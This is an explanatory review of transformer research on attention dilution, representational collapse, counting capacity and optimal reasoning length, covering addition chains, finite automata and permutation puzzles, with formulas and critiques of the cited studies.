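Sharp attention is of little use if the network encodes different inputs in nearly the same way. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that this can happen with a text and a copy whose last token is repeated. If position information fades with distance, the final vectors from which the network predicts the next token become arbitrarily close as the text grows, an effect they call representational collapse. Real models store numbers with limited precision, often 16 bits, so at some length the two vectors become identical and the model has to give both texts the same continuation. They report that the effect also occurs at practical lengths in the open model Gemma 7B.

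A related effect, over-squashing, occurs because tokens pass information only to later positions. An early token can influence the final position through many intermediate positions, while a late token has few such routes, so the prediction can become insensitive to the late token. This would most affect the newest step in a chain of thought. However, routes can differ in how much information they carry, and training can strengthen the direct route from a recent token.

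Barbero and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 a row of ones followed by a single zero and asked for the last element. At about 300 elements, the model began to answer "one". It did better when the zero came first, when the prompt included a hint to check carefully, or when the row alternated between ones and zeros. In counting tasks, its errors grew quickly with length, and "100" was by far its most common answer. A hint could not restore lost information, so the improvement from the hint shows that the information about the zero was not always lost.

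### Vanishing variance

In *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025) measured how much one entry of an attention layer's output varied across 100 different texts of the same length, and how that variation changed with length. They used the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. For random tokens without position information, the standard deviation fell with text length *N* roughly as $N^{-0.5}$, so it roughly halved when the text was four times as long. It also fell for ordinary sentences with position information, though less regularly.

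An attention head's output is a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, so it tends to vary less from text to text as the number of tokens grows, just as the mean of a hundred dice rolls varies less than the mean of four. Li and colleagues prove that this variance goes to zero if the tokens are independent and their value vectors average to zero. Neither condition holds exactly in real text.

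The feed-forward part then receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. Li and colleagues measured the effect in one-layer models trained on sequences of up to 16 items. On a task that required finding the largest item, accuracy fell from 99.6% at 16 items to 78.0% at 1,024 and 20.8% at 16,384. At 4,096 items, rescaling the attention output to a standard spread raised accuracy from 44.2% to 49.2%, an adjustment that sharpens the softmax raised it to 54.2%, and the two together raised it to 58.9%. Some of the loss therefore came from a mismatch that design changes can reduce, but most of the loss remained.

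The evidence from an actual language model comes only from the first layer of a model with a billion parameters. Heads in that layer may average over many tokens while heads in later layers pick out single ones, so the result doesn't show that retrieval becomes unreliable at the same rate.

### Drift during long reasoning

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, apply the idea of instability to the chain of thought itself. They treat each reasoning step as an update to a hidden state that adds a little noise and multiplies existing errors by a factor $e^{\lambda}$. If the reasoning fails once the accumulated error exceeds a tolerance Ψ, the maximum useful number of steps is about

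$$N^* \approx \frac{1}{2\lambda}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\Psi(e^{2\lambda}-1)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise at each step. Because of the logarithm, cleaner steps extend the reasoning only slightly. With λ = 0.1 and a tolerance of 100 times the noise variance, the limit is about 16 steps, and halving the variance raises it only to about 19.

The tests covered ten open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Computing λ directly would take too much computation, so the Halo method estimates it from attention entropy, which is high when an attention head spreads its weight over many tokens. When the accumulated estimate passes a threshold, Halo has the model summarise its reasoning, discards the original text and continues from the summary. On the long-context benchmark RULER, this raised LLaMA-3-70B's success rate from 18.2% to 76.4%, using 1.29 times as many tokens as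 an ordinary chain of thought.

The evidence for drift is weak. It is mainly a two-dimensional t-SNE plot in which the hidden states of ordinary chains spread apart while those of Halo chains stay together, and t-SNE does not reliably preserve distances. Attention entropy is also a poor measure of instability. Its maximum, ln *n* for *n* tokens, grows with the text, so high entropy may only mean that a chain is long. Permutation puzzles are better for measuring entropy because their load is known.

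The reported scores are also inconsistent. For ordinary chains of thought on the Omni-MATH benchmark, *Limited Reasoning Space* gives 12.5% for LLaMA-3-70B in one table and 76.8% for LLaMA-3.1-70B in another, a difference too large to attribute to a new version. The preprint is marked as work in progress. A summary can help, for example, by removing text that competes for attention, dropping false steps or prompting a second look at the problem, so Halo's gains do not show that drift is the cause.

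### How far models can count

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) measured more directly what a model retains. They gave models a string of identical items, such as the letter "a" separated by commas, and asked how many there were. They tested every length in ascending order and marked a reply right only if the count was exact. A model's counting capacity is the length that best separates the lengths it usually counts correctly from those it usually gets wrong. A statistical criterion determines whether two success rates fit the results better than one.

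Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Between the earliest and latest release years, median capacity grew 1.6-fold while context windows grew about 80-fold. Near the limit, accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range of item counts equal to a tenth of the capacity. The wrong answers were often round numbers, such as Gemini 1.5's "100".

Counting is hard for attention because a weighted average of identical value vectors is the same vector, however many there are. The count must be computed from positions or from small differences in weight. If a head gives the opening token and every item the same score, the opening token's weight falls only from 1/51 (0.0196) to 1/52 (0.0192) when the number of items rises from 50 to 51. A count of this size takes only six bits to store, but the network needs fine precision to extract it.

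Representational collapse probably isn't the whole explanation, since models did even worse on sequences that mixed the counted item with others. Extra text by itself also does little harm at these lengths. When Dai and Fan placed a matched amount of other material before the sequence, capacity in two models stayed between 90% and 103% of its usual value.

They also looked for the count inside six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. A linear probe, which estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of the network's internal values, could recover the count at every depth tested. Beyond the capacity limit, the estimate from the earliest layer tested still rose with the true count, but more slowly, while the estimate from the last layer fell. So some of the information was still in the network but did not reach the answer.

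### What reasoning adds to counting and tracking

If limited attention forces a model to write more, writing more should increase what it can do. Among the open models, turning on reasoning raised counting capacity by 64% and 113% in the two whose internal counts were hardest to read. It made no difference in two others and lowered capacity by 40% in another. That model recounted the items in groups and ran out of its token budget, so the decline does not show that the longer text diluted its attention.

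Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in counting capacity was zero. If these models allocated tokens by actual benefit, most would not use so many on a task where they gain nothing.

Reasoning helped much more with object tracking than with counting. In the tracking task, a model reads a history of swaps among four objects and reports where they end up. Among 13 models that can either reason first or answer immediately, reasoning raised tracking capacity in 12, by a median factor of 4.6, compared with 1.07 for counting.

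Dai and Fan attribute the difference to what the text records. A swap names the objects it affects, so a chain of thought can go back through the history one swap at a time and write down the state after each, using the written state as external memory. In a row of identical items, by contrast, a note such as "23 so far" doesn't show where item 23 is. In the dilution formula, *D* is zero between the next item and all the others unless position information separates them. Even when copying such a row, the two models tested made errors after a few hundred items.

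Dai and Fan's experiment on the open model Gemma 4 26B supports this explanation. They left the text of a swap history unchanged but replaced the network's internal values at the last swap with values from a different history. When the model answered without reasoning, 28% to 59% of its answers moved toward the state in the other history, compared with 13% to 39% after a control edit. With reasoning on, the model reread the written history and undid the change in 38 of 39 cases. This shows that the text plays a causal role in rebuilding the state, though only in one model and on short histories.

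The tracking result fits both architectural accounts, since writing out the states reduces the load at each step and also adds passes through the layers. The counting result is harder to explain by depth alone, because extra passes did not help when the text contained nothing the model could use to keep track of the count.

### Steering attention during reasoning

If dilution causes errors in long reasoning, directing attention back to the relevant text should prevent some of them. *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Tian and Zhang, 2025) tests this with a method called ATAR, in which the model alternates between writing short plans and writing the actions that carry them out. ATAR increases attention to the original question during both steps, and also to the current plan while the model writes an action.

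The steering becomes stronger when the model is less certain. Its strength is a base value divided by the harmonic mean of the probabilities the model assigned to its recent tokens, up to a cap. A single low-probability token lowers the harmonic mean sharply. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 0.25, compared with an ordinary mean of 0.63, so the steering would be about four times its base strength.

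On six models with 3 to 30 billion parameters and no built-in reasoning, ATAR was more accurate than an ordinary chain of thought in all 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The gains ranged from 0.3 to 15.4 percentage points. The largest was for Llama 3.2 3B on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where accuracy rose from 35.1% to 50.5%. Some of the gain may come from alternating plans and actions, but Zhang, Tian and Zhang report that a significant part of it disappeared when they removed the steering.

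These accuracy scores don't show whether ATAR made the chains longer or shorter. Under the attention-limit account, better access to the text should allow shorter chains at the same accuracy. But ATAR also requires a plan before each action, which can lengthen the chains by itself. A proper test would keep that format and compare chain lengths at equal accuracy with the steering on and off.

Steering did not match training for long reasoning on harder mathematics. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Phi-4-mini scored 62.6% with ATAR, while the version trained to reason scored 87.8%. Poor attention to the question and plan therefore explains at most part of the gap between the two models.

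### Placing earlier reasoning before the context

Because a transformer cannot look ahead, the order of the text matters. The cup puzzle takes only four bits of memory when the text gives the starting cup first. If the starting cup comes last, a processor that reads the swaps only once has to remember where the ball would end up from each of the ten possible starting cups. There are 10! = 3,628,800 such arrangements, so storing one takes 22 bits. Zou and Tang (2026), in *Trace as State*, prove that this difference is exponential in the worst case, where a state of *b* bits can require $b\,2^b$ bits of memory if it is given last. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so Zou and Tang use the result only as a guide to what might help such a model.

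One method has the model solve a problem five times, then puts the five reasoning traces before the original context for a second attempt. This was compared with putting the same traces after the context, using DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, GLM-5.2 and Qwen 3.7 Max on long lists of graph edges, long conversations and a novel. Placing the traces first was better in 26 of 27 comparisons, though on the novel the advantage was only one or two percentage points.

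The effect was largest on the graph task labelled "Parents" in the table, in which the model must list every node with an edge leading to a given node. In the other graph task, "Search", it must list the nodes found by searching outward from a starting point. The table gives DeepSeek's exact-match scores for several orders of input.

| Input to the model, in order | Search | Parents |
|---|---|---|
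| Context, question (first attempt) | 31.6% | 29.2% |
| Context, traces, question | 41.8% | 43.0% |
| Traces, context, question | 58.8% | 81.8% |
| Traces, question | 46.2% | 43.8% |
| First answers, context, question | 35.4% | 45.4% |
| Question, context, question | 33.4% | 53.0% |
| Context, question, context, question | 49.0% | 50.0% |
| Traces from other problems, context, question | 22.4% | 14.2% |

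Placing the traces first probably helps because the network processes the edges differently when it already has information about what to look for. On Parents, putting the question first was enough to raise the score from 29.2% to 53.0%. Simple dilution cannot explain the advantage of placing the traces first, because both orders contain the same tokens and so the same number of competitors. Distance could play a part, since the context is closer to the question when the traces come first, but several of the controls also have the context close to the question and do much worse.

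Part of the attention limit therefore depends on when information arrives, as it does in the BAPO model. Ordinary reasoning comes after the context, so it cannot change how the network encoded that context. A model may have to write more to make up for this. *Trace as State* does not test this directly, because it mainly measures accuracy, and its five traces and second attempt add to the total number of tokens.

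### Longer reasoning as both remedy and cause

Writing out steps relieves the memory burden, but it also adds text that competes for attention. Zou and Tang found that added text could either help or hurt on the same task. Adding DeepSeek's own traces for a problem raised its Parents score from 29.2% to 81.8%, while adding traces from other problems lowered it to 14.2%. The traces from other problems resembled useful ones, so they probably competed strongly for attention, although their content may also have misled the model.

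The dilution formula shows how attention to the current state can weaken as the text grows. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, each reasoning step adds 20, and the line that contains the current state leads all other tokens by *D* = 10. After 1,000 steps, that line's weight is about 0.51. If the model also checks every step, writing 40 tokens per step instead of 20, the weight is about 0.35. Checking makes each step more reliable but every later lookup a little harder. If a lookup fails and the model responds by checking again, the text grows further, so longer reasoning can compensate for limited attention but also make the problem worse.

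A correlation between long chains and diffuse attention doesn't show which causes which. To separate them, an experiment would have to change the amount of text without changing the recorded state, for example by inserting irrelevant lines or deleting old steps once the current state is written down. If irrelevant lines made the model write more steps to reach the same accuracy, attention dilution would be a cause of reasoning length.

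Dilution also reduces the expected gain from further steps in the formula for the value of computation, regardless of the token price κ. A model that allocated its effort well might therefore stop early even if κ were zero, because another line could make the earlier ones harder to use.

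## Addition chains and finite automata: what sets the best reasoning length

If every added line makes later lookups a little harder, more reasoning should lower accuracy beyond some point. The optimal length is the reasoning length at which a given model is most accurate on a given task, and it can differ from the length the model writes. Experiments that change the optimal length can show which limits it depends on, and reward training can show whether a model learns to reason at that length.

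### Cutting an addition problem into steps

In *When More is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a task in which the experimenter sets the number of steps. Each problem is a nested sum of single digits, and only the last digit of any result counts, so 4 + 6 = 0. For 5 + (4 + ((2 + 1) + 3)), a model can do one addition per step and write 2 + 1 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6, 4 + 6 = 0 and 5 + 0 = 5. It can also do two additions per step, which halves the number of steps but makes each one harder, and write (2 + 1) + 3 = 6 and 5 + (4 + 6) = 5.

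Wu and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with five to nine layers. The problems had 12 to 80 additions, and each solution step contained 1 to 12 of them. A control token before each solution gave the step size, so at test time they could set it or let the model choose. When they set it, any difference in accuracy is an effect of how the problem was divided, whereas a model that chooses freely may produce a long solution because it was already having difficulty.

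As the number of steps increased, accuracy first rose and then fell, in a curve shaped like an upside-down U. In a six-layer model, the peak moved to longer solutions when the problems grew from 16 to 24 and then 32 additions. In models with more layers, the peak came at shorter solutions. A model trained only on problems with 24 additions had these accuracies:

| Additions per step | Steps | Accuracy |
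|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 96% |
| 4 | 6 | 95% |
| 3 | 8 | 94% |
| 2 | 12 | 89% |
| 1 | 24 | 68% |

### A formula for the best number of steps

Wu and colleagues explain the peak by two kinds of error. At each step, the model has to write down the right sub-question, such as (2 + 1) + 3, and then answer it. Let *s* be the chance of an error in the sub-question, *T* the number of additions in the problem and *N* the number of steps. The model's capability *M* is roughly the number of additions it can handle in one step. Each step contains *T*/*N* additions, and Wu and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong answer to it is *T*/(*NM*). If every step has to succeed, the accuracy is

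$$A(N) = a\left[(1-s)\left(1-\frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^N$$

where *a* does not depend on *N*. Cutting the problem more finely makes each answer more reliable, but it also gives the model more sub-questions to get wrong.

To find the peak, take the logarithm of *A* and set its derivative to zero:

$$\ln(1-s) + \ln\left(1-\frac{T}{NM}\right) + \frac{T/(NM)}{1-T/(NM)} = 0$$

With $u = 1/(1 - T/(NM))$, this becomes $\ln(1-s) - \ln u + u - 1 = 0$, which rearranges to

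$$-u\,e^{-u} = -\frac{1-s}{e}$$

The Lambert W function solves equations of this form, since *W*(*x*) is the number *w* for which $we^w = x$. For *x* between −1/*e* and 0 there are two solutions, one on each side of −1. Because *u* is greater than 1, −*u* must be the lower one, written $W_{-1}$. Calling it *Z* and solving for *N* gives

$$N^* = \frac{TZ}{M(Z+1)}, \qquad Z = W_{-1}\left(-\frac{1-s}{e}\right)$$

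For a problem with *T* = 24, a sub-question error of *s* = 0.01 and *a* = 1, *Z* is about −1.15. The best number of steps is then about 4.6 for *M* = 40 and 1.9 for *M* = 100.

| Steps | Accuracy with *M* = 40 | Accuracy with *M* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 24 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

For small *s*, the solution is close to a simpler expression:

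$$N^* \approx \frac{T}{M}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2s}} + \frac{2}{3}\right)$$

The best length therefore depends on reliability as well as capability. Raising *s* from 0.01 to 0.04 shortens it from 4.6 steps to 2.5, about as much as raising *M* from 40 to 74 would. A model may do best with short solutions because it can do a lot in one step, or because it often makes mistakes when setting up a new one.

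Accuracy also changes little near its peak. With *M* = 40, it stays within one percentage point of its maximum from three to eight steps. A penalty per step of 1% of the reward for a correct answer would lower the best number of steps from five to three, and accuracy would fall by only half a point. A small penalty per token could therefore change the length a great deal even when the need for several steps comes from a real limit.

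### Where the formula departs from the data

The formula reproduces the shape of the curve but cannot match all five measured accuracies. Doubling the number of steps from 12 to 24 lowered accuracy from 89% to 68%, which under the formula requires a sub-question error of at least 2.2% per step. At that rate, five steps would succeed at most 89% of the time, even if every answer were right, but the model reached 96%. Wu and colleagues generally tested 100 problems per condition, so each figure could be off by a few points. Still, the gap suggests that the error rate per step is higher when a solution is divided into more steps.

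Their training records also support this. The loss on the sub-questions, a measure of how poorly the model predicted them, was about three times as high with one addition per step as with twelve. Wu and colleagues treat *s* as independent of step size because the corresponding ratio for the answers was about 10,000. Attention dilution could also contribute, since a longer solution contains more lines similar enough to be confused with the current one.

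They set *s* to *T*/*C*, where *C* is a constant, so *s* grows with the size of the problem. The best number of steps then grows roughly with the square root of *T*, so a problem with four times as many additions needs about twice as many steps, each about twice as large. The 2025 preprint does report larger steps on harder problems. But Wu and colleagues presented a revised version at ICLR in 2026, and its figures, as given in the Paper Notes summary of *When More Is Less*, fit a constant *s* better. For 16, 24, 32 and 40 additions, a six-layer model did best with 4, 5, 8 and 10 steps, or four to five additions per step.

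For more general error functions, the preprint proves only a lower bound on the best number of steps. This bound falls as capability rises, but the best number itself need not, so the exact relationship between length and capability depends on the simple linear case.

### What the capability term measures

Wu and colleagues define *M* by what the model can solve in one step, and the derivation doesn't refer to attention, so *M* could reflect limited attention bandwidth, limited depth or insufficient training.

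The experiments varied the number of layers and kept the other settings fixed. Deeper models do best with fewer steps, as the depth-limit account predicts. However, each added layer brings its own attention heads, so deeper models can also gather more information.

The nominal attention bandwidth was ample. A step with twelve additions involves 13 digits, which carry about 43 bits. A standard GPT-2 layer has 12 heads with 64 entries each, so it could deliver 768 bits to a position even if each entry carried only one usable bit. If bandwidth was the limit, the effective bandwidth must have been far below 768 bits.

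Training can also change *M* while the architecture stays the same. According to the Paper Notes summary, Wu and colleagues trained a six-layer model on solutions that sometimes contained an error followed by its correction. The best number of steps fell from five to two on problems with 24 additions, and from ten to five on problems with 40. The network could therefore do twelve additions in one step, so its layers and heads allowed fewer steps than the earlier optimum of five.

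The preprint also shows how much the training data matter. A six-layer model trained only on solutions of the best length was more accurate than a nine-layer model trained on a mixture of lengths, and the gap was wider at 64 additions than at 32. The smaller model may have done better partly because it saw many more examples of the step size it needed.

The formula also complicates the attention-limit account, because an attention limit could shift the optimal length in either direction, depending on which of the model's operations it affects more. If poor attention restricts how many numbers the model can combine in one step, it lowers *M* and lengthens the best solution. But the model also needs attention to find the next sub-question in the problem. If poor attention makes it copy the wrong part, *s* rises and the best solution gets shorter.

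### Reward training and the five-step solution

To test whether training leads a model to use its optimal reasoning length, Wu and colleagues started with a model that had learned solutions of several lengths in equal proportions, all for problems with 24 additions. They trained it further by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers without penalizing length. Over 40 training steps, the model increasingly produced the five-step solution, which had the highest accuracy, 96%.

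They explain this by treating the length as a choice among fixed options. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of choosing length $N_i$, and *J* is the average accuracy over all current choices, training changes the score that determines $\pi_i$ in proportion to

$$\pi_i\,\big(A(N_i) - J\big)$$

Lengths with above-average accuracy become more likely. If the model starts with equal probabilities for the five lengths in the table, the average accuracy is 88.4%. The five-step solution is 7.6 points above the average, while the 24-step solution is 20.4 points below it and quickly becomes rare. Once only the five- and six-step solutions remain, their accuracies differ by one point, so the probabilities shift much more slowly. Wu and colleagues prove that with small enough updates, the process ends at the most accurate length.

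They call the tendency of stronger models toward shorter solutions a simplicity bias, but their proof doesn't assume that models prefer short solutions. The same rule would lengthen solutions that started too short. The result therefore supports the view that models learn in training to allocate length under a constraint. Training favors the length that earns the most reward, which depends on the model's capability.

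Five steps was also the shortest length in the reported comparison, so the experiment does not rule out that the model simply moved toward shorter text. The model could have solved 24 additions in four, three or two steps by doing six, eight or twelve additions at a time. If the starting mixture had included these shorter solutions, a preference for brevity would have led the model to use fewer than five steps, while a preference for accuracy would have kept it at five.

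All the problems in this run also had the same number of additions, so the model could learn one fixed step size without estimating anything about each problem. Training on mixed problem sizes would show whether it learns the best length for each size. Near the peak, where accuracies differ by a point or less, a slight bias in the training objective could also determine the final length.

Wu and colleagues found a similar trend in a full-size language model. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model from Alibaba, on LeetCode programming problems, and its responses became shorter on average as its accuracy rose. They did not establish the optimal length for these problems, so the model may have approached that length or only dropped unnecessary text. The simplicity bias also suggests that fine-tuning should restore performance lost when reasoning gets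 shorter. Permutation puzzles can test this prediction.

### Larger models and shorter solutions in mathematics

Wu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in ordinary mathematics by giving Qwen2.5 models Level 5 questions, the hardest in the MATH set of competition problems. They prompted each model with worked examples at three levels of detail and sampled 60 solutions per question. Over 30 questions, accuracy peaked at 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and at 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter model.

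These estimates are coarse because Wu and colleagues counted each non-empty line as a step and grouped the lengths into bins five lines wide. The Paper Notes summary gives optimal lengths of 11, 10, 3 and 4 steps for models with 1.5, 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. These figures still show the large drop, but the largest model did not have the shortest optimum.

Harder questions also had longer optimal solutions. The correlation between a question's difficulty and its optimal length was 0.57 for the smallest Qwen model and between 0.30 and 0.47 for four larger Qwen and Llama models. The method may have inflated these values, because the same 60 solutions determined both difficulty and optimal length. Few solutions to a hard question are right, so one lucky success in a length bin with few others can make that length look best. Such bins tend to lie at the extremes, including the long end.

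Such samples also make it hard to measure how much excess length reduces accuracy. The 72-billion-parameter model was up to 40 points more accurate at its optimal length than at its longest. But the bins contained different questions, and the longest solutions probably came disproportionately from the hardest ones.

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) removes this problem by comparing chains of thought for the same question. On mathematics benchmarks, the shortest chain was on average 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points more accurate than a randomly chosen one, depending on the model and benchmark, and the longest was 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) also reports that incorrect responses are significantly longer than correct ones. But a chain may be long because the model has taken a wrong turn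 and is trying to recover, so neither result shows that a successful chain would have failed if the model had written more.

Prompts that ask for shorter text produce a different curve. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested many formats, including bullet points, numbers only and Chinese, and found that almost all lay on the same curve of accuracy against length. For one example question, nearly every response above a certain number of tokens was right and the others were wrong. This looks like a minimum length with no penalty for exceeding it. The two findings are compatible, because compressed responses mainly cover the rising part of the curve and the flat part near the peak.

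The peak may also be missing on very hard problems. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) likewise derives a shorter optimal length for more capable models, but no clear optimum appeared in its hardest test condition. Accuracy could still fall with length in that condition.

Other theories predict the same trends, so accumulating errors are only one possible explanation. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (Gan, Hao and Liu, 2025) compares writing a chain of thought to training a model. In this comparison, a chain too short to solve the problem resembles underfitting, and one that is too long resembles overfitting. Gan and colleagues too found that, under reinforcement learning, length settled at higher values on harder mathematics and lower values in more capable models. The step-by-step theory of Wu and colleagues is easier to test, since an experimenter can measure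 how often a model miscopies or wrongly answers a sub-question. Gan and colleagues define their central quantities in terms of abstract meaning and say that these definitions are theoretical tools that one cannot compute.

### Tasks as finite automata

In the addition task, a larger problem has more operations to perform in order and more numbers to keep available. In *Critical Thinking*, Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025) described tasks as deterministic finite automata to try to separate the length of a computation from the complexity of the situation it tracks.

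A deterministic finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states. It starts in one state and reads a sequence of symbols, and the current state and symbol together determine the next state. The machine accepts the input if it ends in a state marked as accepting. For example, a machine that finds the parity of 00110 needs two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", changes state at each 1, and ends in "even" after five transitions.

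Lee and colleagues varied the number of states, *k*, and the run length, which is the number of transitions needed to reach the answer. They used ten tasks, including tracking a pointer around a circular array, following objects through a series of swaps, checking nested brackets and predicting the output of short Python programs. In the pointer task, a larger array means more states, and a longer list of moves means a greater run length. The models saw an ordinary description of each task, not the automaton.

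They tested 15 models without instructions about length, grouped the responses by token count and looked for the most accurate group in each setting. Accuracy peaked at a particular length in every setting where the model could do the task reliably enough for the analysis.

In the 11 models with reported correlations, optimal length rose strongly with run length (average correlation about 0.8) and weakly with the number of states (about 0.23). The correlation with run length was at least 0.60 in every model. The correlation with the number of states varied widely, from −0.88 in a small reasoning model based on Qwen to 0.84 in Qwen2.5-32B. Without the small reasoning model, the average correlation with the number of states would be 0.34.

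A linear formula based on both quantities predicted optimal length fairly well in new settings, explaining 65% of the variation on average. Keeping only responses near the predicted length raised accuracy by up to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Length is therefore a useful signal, though long responses may again be a symptom of errors. In one failure that Lee and colleagues print, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly recounts a string of brackets and gets 18, 19 and 20. This resembles the difficulty that Dai and Fan found with rows of identical items, where nothing in the written text helps the model keep its place.

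Training also made a large difference here. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 have the same architecture, but R1 had further training for reasoning. In the pointer task, the optimal length ranged from 99 to 549 tokens for V3 and from 258 to 1,683 tokens for R1, depending on the setting. R1 is the stronger reasoner but has the longer optimum, contrary to a general rule that more capable models do best with shorter text. However, Lee and colleagues could find an optimum only among the lengths each model wrote, and R1 may rarely have written responses as short as V3's. They also counted tokens, while Wu and colleagues counted steps, and R1 may use more tokens for the same step.

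### Sequential depth or load

The strong effect of run length is consistent with the depth-limit account, since each transition depends on the previous state, but it could also arise because longer runs contain more information. If each update has 16 possible values, ten updates contain 40 bits and twenty contain 80. A network that had to bring all the updates to one position before processing them would need about twice as many steps for the longer run, as the depth-limit account also predicts.

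In the BAPO model of Schnabel and colleagues, run length should matter much less, because the summary of the prefix only has to identify one of *k* states, which takes log₂ *k* bits however long the run is. A limit on the information that crosses a cut therefore doesn't easily explain the strong effect of run length. Limited depth would explain it more easily, as would a habit of writing one line per transition. An allocation policy would produce the same pattern if each written transition made a correct answer more likely.

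The weak effect of the number of states may not be evidence against the importance of load, because the load may hardly have changed. Going from 2 states to 32 adds only four bits. Two of the pointer problems that Lee and colleagues print use arrays with 17 and 81 positions, where specifying a position takes about 4.1 and 6.3 bits. A correlation tends to be low when one variable covers a narrow range, even if a larger change in it would have a strong effect.

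In several tasks, *k* is also only a rough stand-in for the number of states:

- For nested logical expressions, it is the number of different operators.
- For Python programs, it is the size of the syntax tree, a diagram of the program's grammatical structure.
- For nested brackets, it combines the maximum depth with the number of bracket types. With a depth of two and four types, there are 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 possible sets of open brackets, far more than either number suggests.
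- In a puzzle about liars and truth-tellers, both *k* and the run length equal the number of people, so the task cannot separate them. The model needs to remember only whether the latest person tells the truth, which takes one bit.

A fair test of load would keep the number of operations fixed and vary the amount of information to track over a much wider range. Permutations make this possible because the same list of swaps can be used for a small load or a large one. Following one cup among ten takes about 3.3 bits, while remembering the arrangement of all ten takes about 21.8.

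## Permutation puzzles: a test of attention limits against a preference for short reasoning

In a permutation puzzle, a model must rearrange a row of items into a target order. These puzzles look like a good test of attention limits because the experimenter knows how many moves each one takes and how many bits describe each arrangement. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used them to compare two explanations for failures on long problems. The first, which they attribute to Wu and colleagues, who described the simplicity bias, is that models could keep track of the arrangement but prefer short reasoning. The second is that attention cannot hold an exact state over many steps.

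They presented the study at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, and concluded that the limit is architectural. In a later version, they still favor this conclusion but withdraw or qualify several of the arguments for it.

### The puzzle and the five conditions

Each puzzle gives a starting arrangement of 8, 12 or 16 items and a target, and each move swaps two neighbours. For example, three swaps put the row 3 1 4 2 5 in order:

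3 1 4 2 5 → 1 3 4 2 5 → 1 3 2 4 5 → 1 2 3 4 5

The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. This equals the number of pairs in the wrong order, which is three here (3 and 1, 3 and 2, and 4 and 2). Repeatedly swapping any neighbouring pair that is in the wrong order gives a shortest solution, so the puzzle requires little planning. The hard part is carrying out dozens of swaps without a mistake. A program checks each answer by applying the model's swaps to the starting arrangement, and gives no partial credit.

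Guo and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and four open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. There were five conditions:

- Free reasoning: the model receives the puzzle and writes out its solution step by step.
- Correct depth: the prompt also gives the number of swaps in the shortest solution.
- Exact solver: the model can call a program that finds a shortest solution.
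- Encouragement: the prompt tells the model to take as many steps as it needs and recommends longer, more careful reasoning.
- Fine-tuning: the model first trains on worked solutions of the shortest possible length, then receives the free-reasoning prompt.

Free reasoning is still constrained, because the model is asked to write one line per swap, followed by the resulting arrangement. A puzzle of depth 30 therefore takes at least 30 lines. In the addition task of Wu and colleagues, by contrast, the number of operations per step could vary.

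The study also covers seven other kinds of task, from simulated automata to locating bugs in software. The first version gave a total of 720,000 evaluations, as if every model had been tested under every condition on every task. That would be 480 combinations, but the later version reports results for only about 173.

### An error rate that rises with each step

The formula of Wu and colleagues gives every step in a solution the same error rate. Guo and colleagues let the rate rise with the step number *d*:

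$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma\,\frac{d}{L_{\text{eff}}}$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ is the starting error rate, γ represents how quickly attention deteriorates, and $L_{\text{eff}}$ is meant to be the number of steps over which attention keeps a usable record of the state. A solution with *m* steps succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success, $P_m$, is the product of all the factors $1-\epsilon(i)$. Since $1-x$ is never greater than $e^{-x}$, this gives

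$$P_m \le e^{-\epsilon_0 m} \times e^{-\gamma m(m+1)/(2L_{\text{eff}})}$$

The exponent of the second factor grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so long solutions fail more often than they would at a constant error rate.

For GPT-4o, $\epsilon_0$ = 0.02, γ = 0.15 and $L_{\text{eff}}$ = 150, so the error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, reaching 5% at step 30. Guo and colleagues fitted these parameters to the accuracy curve, so the good match is not independent evidence. Only the ratio of γ to $L_{\text{eff}}$ affects the result, so values of 0.3 and 300 would fit just as well, and the fitted value of 150 steps does not measure how long attention keeps its record.

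A constant error rate produces a similar curve over much of the range. In the traces Guo and colleagues analysed, 3.1% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong. The table compares a constant rate of 3.1% with the fitted formula.

| Steps | Success with rising error rate | Success with constant 3.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 22 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

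A statistical comparison across 5,000 puzzles does favor a rising rate, but part of the rise may come from puzzle size. Eight items can have at most 28 pairs in the wrong order, so every puzzle deeper than 28 has at least 12 items. Describing an arrangement takes about 15 bits for 8 items, 29 for 12 and 44 for 16. A longer row also gives the model more chances to miscopy a number on each line.

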